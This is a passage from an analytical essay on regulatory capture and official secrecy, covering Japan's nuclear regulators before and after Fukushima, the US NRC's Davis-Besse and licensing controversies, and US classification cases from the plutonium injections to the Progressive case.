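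After the attacks of September 2001, the American nuclear regulator made plants prepare equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA, Japan's regulator at the time, learned of this but kept the information to itself. NAIIC, the parliamentary commission that investigated the Fukushima accident, thought it might have been prevented if NISA had passed on the non-sensitive parts and required utilities to act on them. In 2006 NISA also resisted the Nuclear Safety Commission's plan to adopt international standards for emergency planning, because it feared the standards would alarm residents and set back the plutonium-fuel programme.

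Around 2010, the regulators began moving towards making measures against severe accidents compulsory rather than voluntary. The utilities lobbied them through their trade body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. In their negotiating papers, the utilities repeatedly wrote that new rules must not weaken their position in lawsuits or force upgrades that would keep existing reactors from running.

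### How far the documents prove capture

The test that Carpenter and Moss propose starts with the public interest, which is hard to determine from Japan's laws. NAIIC complained that those laws put the promotion of nuclear power ahead of public safety, so a lenient regulator was partly doing what the legislature wanted. But the laws also required reactors to be safe, and NISA did not serve that purpose when it tolerated TEPCO's delay. By the time of the accident, the final report on the earthquake check was more than a year and a half overdue.

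The industry's intent is easier to show than its effect on the regulators, because the negotiating papers record what the industry wanted and how it meant to get it. The regulators had their own reason to resist stricter rules. Residents were suing over the regulators' earlier approvals, and a new requirement for old plants would have suggested that those approvals were wrong. The regulators might have held back even without lobbying, and nobody can say how much the lobbying and their self-interest each contributed.

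The 1992 request to the utilities is the most damaging document, because in it the regulator asked the firms to argue for a conclusion that favoured them. But it doesn't prove that anyone was insincere. Power lines in Japan had usually been working again within about half an hour of failing, and officials may honestly have expected that to continue.

Hindsight makes the tsunami evidence look stronger than it was. The 2006 discussions show that NISA knew what a very large wave would do, but they don't show that it thought such a wave was likely. Some experts doubted the 2002 forecast from the start. Papers published by MEXT (2026), the education and science ministry, describe a letter sent on 8 August 2002 to the chairman of the committee that produced the forecast. The writer called the forecast far more uncertain than those for other parts of the coast and asked the committee to leave what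 was unknown as unknown. The chairman replied that the committee was aware of the uncertainty and would consider how to present it.

The forecast was uncertain, but that did not justify doing nothing. If waterproofing a room costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, it is worth doing whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. TEPCO was also selective about uncertainty. According to NAIIC, it used a low estimate of how often large tsunamis occur to defend inaction, but declined to carry out a full probabilistic safety assessment on the grounds that the method was too uncertain.

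Japan's courts have been more forgiving. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, because a seawall built to match the 2002 forecast would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami of 2011. One justice dissented, arguing that the government should also have required watertight buildings. In March 2025 the same court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives charged with criminal negligence. These rulings concern liability for the accident, not whether NISA judged well given what it knew at the time.

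Apart from capture, the best explanation for much of the record is that NISA lacked expertise. Its generalists could hardly check a tsunami model that specialists disputed, and NAIIC lists their lack of expertise among the reasons they gave way. But NISA needed no expertise to notice that TEPCO had missed its June 2009 deadline. The evidence supports a finding of corrosive capture, though the agency's fear of lawsuits and the ministry's role in promoting nuclear power made capture much easier for the industry.

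### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. It can also apply new safety rules to old reactors, which NISA had no clear power to do.

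Most of the NRA's first staff came from NISA, so to change their incentives, the law also bars them from moving back to government bodies that promote nuclear power. NAIIC wanted no exceptions to this rule, but the law allowed them for the first five years. Even now, an official can return to a part of the economy ministry that doesn't deal with nuclear power.

The separation between the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and the economy ministry has weakened at the top. In 2022 former ministry officials held the three highest posts in the NRA's secretariat for the first time. That year the government wanted to loosen the 60-year limit on a reactor's operating life by excluding years spent shut down. Secretariat staff met ministry officials privately several times before the commissioners discussed the change in public. The commissioners approved it in February 2023 by four votes to one.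 The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not make reactors safer.

The NRA has also made decisions that hurt the industry. From 2021 to December 2023 it effectively barred TEPCO from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, reactor 2 at the Tsuruga plant. Japanese rules forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault, and the plant's operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, could not rule one out. The company had also altered descriptions of rock samples in its application. Its main shareholders are the big utilities, so the refusal cost much of the industry money.

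By then the NRA had approved 17 reactors and refused one. That ratio is weak evidence of leniency, because owners retired many older plants rather than pay for upgrades, and the weakest candidates never applied. The reviews have also been slow. Reactor 3 at Tomari passed in July 2025, twelve years after its owner applied. Such delays could come from careful work or from an agency protecting itself from blame, and it's impossible to tell which from the approval count.

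### The Hamaoka data

Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart reactors 3 and 4 at Hamaoka, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the site might experience. Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves and used the one closest to their average. Outside lawyers hired to investigate found that its staff had picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

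The trick works because staff can generate as many waves as they like on a computer. Suppose the waves average 1,200 gal, but the staff prefer a wave of 1,000. They keep generating waves until they have enough on either side of 1,000, discard the rest, and present the 1,000-gal wave as typical. Every wave in the file is a real result of the model, so a reviewer who sees only the chosen 20 has little chance of noticing the selection.

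The NRA accepted Chubu's estimate of 1,200 gal in September 2023. It opened its own investigation after an informant contacted it in February 2025, AFP reported. Chubu kept falsifying data after the investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). In January 2026, the company admitted that staff might have chosen the data deliberately to make the plant look safer and speed up the review, The Independent reported. The NRA suspended the review.

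In September 2026 the lawyers reported improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. They found that employees had felt pressured by senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. The NRA's secretariat has since rated the violation in the most serious of four categories, and a penalty is likely before the end of the year, according to Zhang's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

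Nothing in the affair suggests that the NRA wanted to help Chubu. It acted on a tip, which its predecessors had been slow to do in 2000, and it stopped the review once the company admitted the problem. But without the informant it might never have found the fraud, because it still relied on Chubu's own calculations, which the company had falsified. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) criticises "homework style" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the operator has completed them.

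On 24 November 2026 Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the Diet, asked the NRA to check the utilities' work by running its own analyses. The NRA declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026) in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. Repeating every calculation would take many specialists, but spot checks would take far fewer. More than nine in ten of the suspect Hamaoka assessments turned out to be improper, so an NRA analyst who generated a fresh set of waves for one or two of them would have had a good chance of seeing that Chubu's average was wrong.

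## Nuclear regulation in the United States

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation 37 years before Japan did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting the industry and keeping it safe. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing rules strict enough to stop the industry from growing. During the 1960s, an increasing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

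Judging by its budget, the AEC seems to have put developing nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1969 it spent $239 million on developing and regulating civilian reactors, of which $9 million, or 3.8%, went to regulation. The share had risen to 14% by 1974, but the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff. The development side managed research on reactor safety, so the regulators depended on it for much of their evidence.

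That dependence mattered in the early 1970s, when the AEC held long public hearings on the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. Scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind those systems. The AEC was also responsible for nuclear material that thieves could make into bombs, and one of its internal studies found the protection of privately held material "entirely inadequate".

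By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two duties belonged in different agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A second new agency took over research and weapons, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

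The administration's original bill would only have renamed the AEC and left its regulatory division as it was. The Senate committee wanted the regulator to have its own research staff, because it thought the separation would otherwise be incomplete. But nearly all of the NRC's first employees came from the AEC, much as the first staff of Japan's new regulator later came from the old one.

### Who pays for the NRC

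The companies the NRC regulates pay for most of its work. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out a budget of $971.5 million, of which the agency must collect $818.8 million, or 84%, in fees. About $188 million of this comes from service fees, which the NRC mostly charges by the hour for work such as reviewing an application. The other $631 million comes from annual fees on licence holders.

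Billing more hours does not directly give the NRC more money to spend, because Congress sets its total budget and the annual fees cover whatever the service fees do not. If the NRC finished its reviews faster and billed $50 million less for them, it would charge existing licence holders $50 million more and have the same amount to spend. Critics, including President Donald Trump in his May 2025 executive order on reforming the agency, say that hourly billing rewards the NRC for being slow. A long queue of applications might help it argue for more staff the following year, but that is a much weaker incentive than a direct profit on each hour.

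Fees could also make a regulator too friendly to the firms that pay them. The same worry arises with the fees drug companies pay the FDA. Owners of commercial reactors can't take their fees to another supervisor, as savings banks could when the Office of Thrift Supervision courted them. But they have a direct financial interest in a smaller NRC and can lobby Congress for one.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

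The fuel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, sits in a steel vessel under a bolted lid. In 2001 the lid was about six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it to guide the control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel, so a leaking nozzle could let the acid eat into the lid.

In early 2001 the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A crack all the way round could let the pressure shoot a nozzle out of the lid, and the reactor would then lose cooling water. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at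 the end of March 2002.

By November, operators had found cracks at all six other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, and the agency's lawyers and senior managers approved it. FirstEnergy's president told the head of the NRC's reactor office that an early shutdown would hurt the company and that new fuel would not arrive until February. On 28 November FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then and take other precautions.

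About a dozen NRC staff met that day to consider the offer. Three voted to go ahead with the shutdown order. A manager then called a second vote on the narrower question of whether a nozzle was likely to fail before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The NRC dropped the order.

When FirstEnergy shut the reactor down, it found cracks in five nozzles. Beside one of them, a cavity about five inches long went through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only the lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back the reactor's cooling water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by Congress's audit office, reports that the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

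### How the owner's costs weighed in the decision

The NRC's inspector general investigates the agency from inside. In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), his office found that the delay was driven "in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The staff were following official policy when they considered the company's costs, because one of the NRC's performance goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

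The inspector general also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, even though the rules allowed the NRC to act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe.

The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on behalf of all the commissioners and rejected nearly all of the criticism. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), he argued that the staff had accepted the delay only after agreeing that it raised no significant safety concern. He added that the original request had allowed owners to make a case for waiting, that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity when it made the decision. He conceded that the staff had taken a year to write down their reasons and should have done so sooner.

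Meserve was right that the cavity alone can't show that the decision about the cracks was wrong. But the decision had problems even given what the NRC knew. Two days after the vote, the staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles. GAO's consultants later found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and GAO said that even this estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC (2004) called that last claim factually incorrect.

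The NRC could also have found the corrosion earlier. Its inspectors knew of boric acid on the lid and of air monitors clogged with it, but did not realise what these signs meant. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. NRC management later accepted that its work during the plant's refuelling in April 2000 showed an "institutional failure", according to *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004). In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC about the plant.

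A regulator that cared only about the public might still accept six more weeks of a very small risk to avoid an expensive shutdown, so considering a company's costs is not in itself capture. At Davis-Besse, however, the staff changed their minds within two weeks and left no written analysis of how much the precautions reduced the risk. They had also worried about defending a shutdown order in court, although FirstEnergy's president said he would have closed the plant if the NRC had telephoned and told him to. These facts support a suspicion of cultural capture, but nobody has shown that the staff knowingly put the company ahead of the public.

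### The charge that the NRC is too cautious

Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC has the opposite fault. They say that, like the timid official in the first section, it takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for the clean electricity a new reactor would produce. The NRC seldom needs to reject an application, because it can keep asking questions until the applicant runs out of money.

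The usual example is NuScale, a company that designed a small reactor to be built in a factory. NuScale applied for certification of the design at the end of 2016, and said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020 and issued the certification in January 2023, six years after the application. Even with the certification, nobody could build the reactor without a separate licence for a particular site.

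Some of that time made the reactor safer. In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, outside experts who advise the NRC, pointed out that during emergency cooling, steam would condense into water with very little boron, which might restart the nuclear reaction if it flowed back into the core. NuScale changed the design. The $500 million also includes engineering and testing that any careful company would have had to do, so it overstates the cost of regulation.

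The NRC's main reply is that the speed of a review depends on the quality of the application. In January 2022 it rejected an application from the start-up Oklo after nearly two years because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. In May 2025 it approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor after less than two years. The approval came only days after Trump's order, so the order can't explain the faster review. However, the new design was similar to NuScale's first, so its approval is little evidence of how quickly the agency could review a completely new one.

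Licensing is also a small part of what has gone wrong with American nuclear projects. NuScale's first customers, a group of utilities in the western states, cancelled their plant in Idaho in November 2023. Its estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The $4 billion increase was about eight times what NuScale said it had spent on its application.

The NRC took about four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license the two newest large reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The builders finished the first in 2023 and the second in 2024, and the total cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. The builders had started with an unfinished design and had trouble with factory-made parts.

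In a 2020 article in *Joule*, the engineer Philip Eash-Gates and his colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

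These findings suggest that a faster NRC would not by itself have made Vogtle cheap, but they don't clear the agency completely. Strict rules on paperwork and inspection can slow construction, and a study may record the delay as low productivity. Fear of a long review may also discourage companies from proposing anything new, and those companies don't appear in construction data.

### The ADVANCE Act and the executive order

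Congress responded to the complaints about the NRC's caution by passing the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. President Joe Biden signed it in July 2024. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. It also cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors, which now pay $154 an hour for certain work instead of the standard $337, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*.

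Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. The order required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12, and to cap the fees for each review. It also required the agency to finish revising all of its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026.

Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden. By law, a president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are rowing in the same direction, but did not accuse Hanson of misconduct.

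The NRC has not finished rewriting its rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September 2026 that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The largest piece is a 553-page proposal on licensing that the NRC published in July. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks it may be the most consequential in a generation. The agency has also proposed narrower environmental reviews and changes to a rule that protects people from radiation.

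Several smaller changes are final or nearly so:

- **Fees.** Caps on the fees for many reviews took effect in August 2026. In the same rule, the NRC left the 12- and 18-month deadlines for later.
- **Test reactors.** Companies applying for a commercial licence can use safety analyses and test results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to the reactor regulations completed under the order.
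- **Hearings.** When members of the public challenge an application, the hearing will start while the staff are still reviewing it. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026).
- **Outside experts.** The committee that found the boron problem at NuScale will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other important safety questions. The NRC announced this in November as a "direct final" rule, a fast procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

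While doing all this, the agency expected to have about 121 fewer full-time staff working directly on its main tasks in 2026 than in 2025, mostly because of the government's resignation programme and other voluntary departures.

### Cure or political capture

Supporters see these changes as a cure for institutional self-interest. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, had argued for years that the NRC should consider a reactor's benefits as well as its dangers. A deadline and a cap on fees give the agency reasons to avoid delay, but they don't force it to approve anything, because a refusal also meets the deadline.

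Critics think the White House is taking control of the regulator. When Trump signed the order, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said it would weaken independent oversight and endanger the public. The new mission has also revived the old worry about a dual mandate. Unlike the AEC, the NRC doesn't build or pay for reactors, but its chairman now describes its work as "enabling" the expansion of nuclear technology.

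The rule on test reactors brings the two duties closest together, because the Department of Energy promotes nuclear power and will now supply some of the safety evidence. E&E News reported in July 2025 that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team had told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" designs that the other departments had tested. The final rule contains no such instruction, and applicants must still meet all of the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial reactor differs from the one tested. How well the NRC checks those explanations will depend on its staff and on how free they feel to say no.

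Most of the programme is political influence rather than political capture. Voters elected a president who wanted more nuclear power, Congress had already asked for faster licensing, and the new rules apply to every applicant. Hanson's dismissal is more worrying, because a commissioner who can be fired for disagreeing with the president has a good reason to approve a reactor the president wants. Congress had limited the grounds for removal to prevent this.

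The president also has a financial interest in the industry. In December 2025 Trump Media, whose largest shareholder is a trust that holds his shares, agreed to merge with TAE, a company developing fusion power. TAE's machines would need a licence from the NRC or from a state that regulates on its behalf. There is no public evidence that the NRC has favoured TAE or any other company with connections to the White House.

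## Government secrecy and the classification system

Classification is the system a government uses to mark information as secret and decide who may see it. Officials act as gatekeepers for weapons designs, intelligence reports and diplomatic messages, much as the NRC does for reactors. Outsiders can check the NRC for favouritism by reading its licensing decisions, most of which are public, but they usually can't read the classified document that would prove officials were hiding a mistake. The best-documented abuses are therefore old ones, revealed when the government opened its files decades later.

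### How information becomes secret

The United States has three levels of classification, based on how much damage a leak could do to national security. Leaking Confidential information could cause damage, leaking Secret information could cause serious damage, and leaking Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. These rules come from an executive order, which a president can change without Congress. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is an exception, because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, protects it from the moment it is created.

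Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority can make it. In the year to September 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 such delegations, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). ISOO is a unit of the National Archives that inspects how agencies handle secrets.

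Far more documents become secret through derivative classification than through original decisions to classify. If an authorised official classifies a missile's range as Secret, an analyst who mentions the range in a briefing has to mark that part Secret, and so does a colleague who quotes it in an email. Anyone with a security clearance can classify in this way, although only the first official decided that the range needed protection.

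In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. These are the latest government-wide figures, according to Lauren Harper in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. ISOO stopped publishing the count because the agencies' data were so poor. The 49 million figure certainly overstates the number of separate secrets. When ISOO inspected an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, it found that most were email replies or forwarded messages.

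The cost is just as uncertain. infoDOCKET (2018) reported that ISOO put it at more than $18.39 billion for 2017. Agencies' reported spending on security clearance investigations alone fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. ISOO can't tell whether spending really changed that much or agencies counted it differently.

### Why needless secrecy is the safe choice

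An official who leaks a secret can lose their clearance, and with it their career, and go to prison under the Espionage Act. The executive order on classification also allows penalties for deliberately classifying too much, but agencies hardly ever impose them. The official gains almost nothing from releasing a harmless document, because the benefits go to historians, journalists and voters.

This bias can be very strong. In the first section's example, the public should accept a risk of up to 10%. With the same stakes, an official who takes the blame for all of the harm but gets credit for only a hundredth of the benefit will keep a document secret if the chance that releasing it would do harm is more than about 0.1%.

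Employees who think a document is wrongly classified can challenge the decision. In the year to September 2024, only one such challenge, from someone at the National Security Agency, reached the government's appeals panel. The panel sided with the agency but told it to mark more precisely which parts were secret.

This bias towards caution can arise without any bad motive. But some officials have also used secrecy to protect their agency from blame, and in one case they said so in writing.

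### The plutonium injections

In the mid-1940s, doctors working for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, injected plutonium into hospital patients to find out how long it stayed in the body. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) inherited the project's files on 1 January 1947. A medical officer had just recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing that the declassification rules protected.

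The AEC refused to release the report. On 28 February one of its declassification officers called it "the most dangerous" of the documents under review, because it described experiments on people and did not mention their consent. The officer warned of "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow. In March the head of the AEC's medical division agreed that release would be unwise, "primarily because of medical legal aspects".

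On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC wrote a memo with a general instruction to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to mark such documents Secret. The memo became public in 1994 through a presidential inquiry, as Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported.

That inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), reported that a declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory asked again in July 1947 about releasing the report. The officer passed on the view of the laboratory's biology and health directors that release would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused, on the grounds that the patients had received the plutonium for no medical benefit.

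In letters of April and November 1947, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required future experiments to have a reasonable hope of benefiting the patient and written evidence of consent. The AEC then used these conditions to decide which old experiments it could make public, so the public could learn only about those that had met them. None of the seventeen plutonium injections carried out before the letters met the conditions, and the reports on them stayed secret.

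This is unusually good evidence of institutional self-interest, because officials wrote down their reasons and the organisation's own scientists told them that release would do no harm. In April 1949, the AEC's public relations and insurance staff were still reviewing medical reports before release. A later report on the injections became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

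The officials had a partial defence. The rules of the time allowed them to classify information to protect the government's "prestige", and ACHRE thought some of them may have believed that public anger would itself endanger national security. But ACHRE also found that the AEC was telling the public it kept scientific information secret only for reasons of national security. The AEC would have had less reason to conceal its real criteria if it had thought they were defensible.

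President Harry Truman restricted classification to national security in 1951, and the current order forbids officials to use it to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Truman's restriction seems to have helped, since the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government classified the existence of radiation research on people. But officials could still keep information from the press informally, and as late as the early 1970s they reportedly gave public relations as a reason for withholding details of the plutonium injections.

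### The accident report in United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The crash killed nine of the thirteen people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The government first relied on Air Force regulations that kept accident investigations confidential. When the trial judge rejected that argument, the secretary of the Air Force added that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The government refused to let even the judge read the report in private, so he ruled for the widows, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*.

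In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned that ruling by six votes to three and recognised a "state secrets privilege" for the first time. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that a judge should not insist on seeing a document, even in private, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. The justices had not read the report either. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded them.

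In 2000, one engineer's daughter obtained the declassified report. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud, court*, it mentioned "secret electronic gear" without describing it and was otherwise mostly an account of negligence. The Air Force had ordered heat shields for B-29 engines to prevent fires, but nobody had fitted them to this plane. The crew also made mistakes after the fire started.

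The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the government had committed fraud. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, government lawyers replied that papers that look trivial today may have been sensitive half a century ago. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the families had not proved perjury (FindLaw, *Herring v. US*, 2005). The court thought the Air Force might have meant to protect details of how the B-29 worked, as well as the equipment it was testing.

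That reading is possible but generous. The Soviet Union had captured several B-29s during the war and was flying its own copy by 1947, so it could have learned little from an account of missing heat shields. The government's change of argument also looks suspicious. Still, the Air Force had a legitimate reason to keep accident reports confidential, because pilots and mechanics speak more freely to investigators when their words can't be used in court. No document shows that anyone invoked military secrets to hide the negligence, so the evidence supports a suspicion of institutional self-interest but doesn't prove it.

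The ruling does the same damage whatever the motive. The trial judge could have read the report in an afternoon, removed the few words about secret equipment and given the widows the rest. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Court decided the case so poorly that nobody should rely on it to support unchecked executive power. Judges can still ask to see documents in private when the government claims the privilege, but *Reynolds* gives them a reason not to.

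### The Pentagon Papers and the Moynihan Commission

In 1971, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret history of American policy in Vietnam. He gave the justices a sealed brief listing eleven items that he said were especially dangerous. The Court ruled against him, and the newspapers went on publishing. Griswold later said that the secrets had not been worth defending.

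Griswold wrote in The Washington Post in 1989 that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication. He added that there was massive overclassification and that classifiers worried mainly about "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another".

Griswold's verdict carries weight because it went against his own side. But the newspapers never received the whole history. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked it, had held back the volumes on peace negotiations because he thought releasing them might disrupt the talks, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether those volumes needed protection. Griswold also made an exception for weapons systems and accepted that plans and negotiations might need secrecy for a short time.

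Eight years later a bipartisan commission of members of Congress, officials and outside experts, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, unanimously reached a similar conclusion about the whole system. The Moynihan Commission (1997) described secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one whose extent and content the public can't see. Stigler had assumed that voters don't bother to learn about regulations that cost each of them little, but even voters who make the effort can't learn what is kept secret.

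The commission also thought that excessive secrecy put important secrets at risk, because people stop respecting a stamp they see on trivial documents. It wanted Congress to set the rules by law, to require officials to show a need for secrecy and weigh it against the benefit of openness, and to have most secrets expire after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them. Congress created an advisory board on declassification in 2000 but never passed the main law the commission wanted.

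### Secrets worth keeping

Some secrets deserved protection. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Stricter protection of the design would have served the public, and nobody was keeping it secret to avoid embarrassment.

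Outsiders can also misjudge a document by reading it in isolation. An order for fuel, a list of cancelled leave and a request for a weather forecast may each be harmless, but together they can show when a warship will sail. Intelligence officials call this the mosaic problem. A historian who sees one page may not know what a foreign analyst who already has the others could learn from it. But officials can make the same argument about any document, and outsiders can't test it without seeing the other documents. The same difficulty arises with encryption and the government's classified threshold for AI models.

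The *Progressive* case of 1979 tested both arguments. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons rather than keeping the weapons from other countries.

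The government sued to stop Morland's article, arguing that he had put together information that remained secret under the Atomic Energy Act, even if some of the pieces were public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped design the bomb and later campaigned for arms control, supported the government in a sworn statement. His support makes it hard to dismiss the case as an attempt to protect the AEC's successors from embarrassment.

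In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. Even a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh a much more likely loss of some of a magazine's freedom to publish, so his decision was reasonable if the article really did raise that chance.

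Evidence soon appeared that Morland's article was less dangerous than the government said. A researcher found a technical report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had been since officials declassified it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that covered much of the same ground as the article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

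No one has shown that any country used Morland's article to build a bomb, though a country that did would have been unlikely to announce it. The case supports strict secrecy for detailed designs, materials and manufacturing methods, none of which Morland had. It gives less support for protecting a general principle nearly three decades after its discovery, when a determined amateur could work it out. By suing, the government also signalled to foreign weapons programmes that Morland was probably right.

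### The appeals panel

Most disputes over secrecy never reach a court. Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document for release, and can appeal within the agency if it refuses. Since 1996, people who lose that appeal have been able to take their case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the director of national intelligence and the White House national security staff. The CIA can also vote when the panel considers CIA documents. The panel decides by majority vote, so the agency that classified a document can't block its release alone.

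| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

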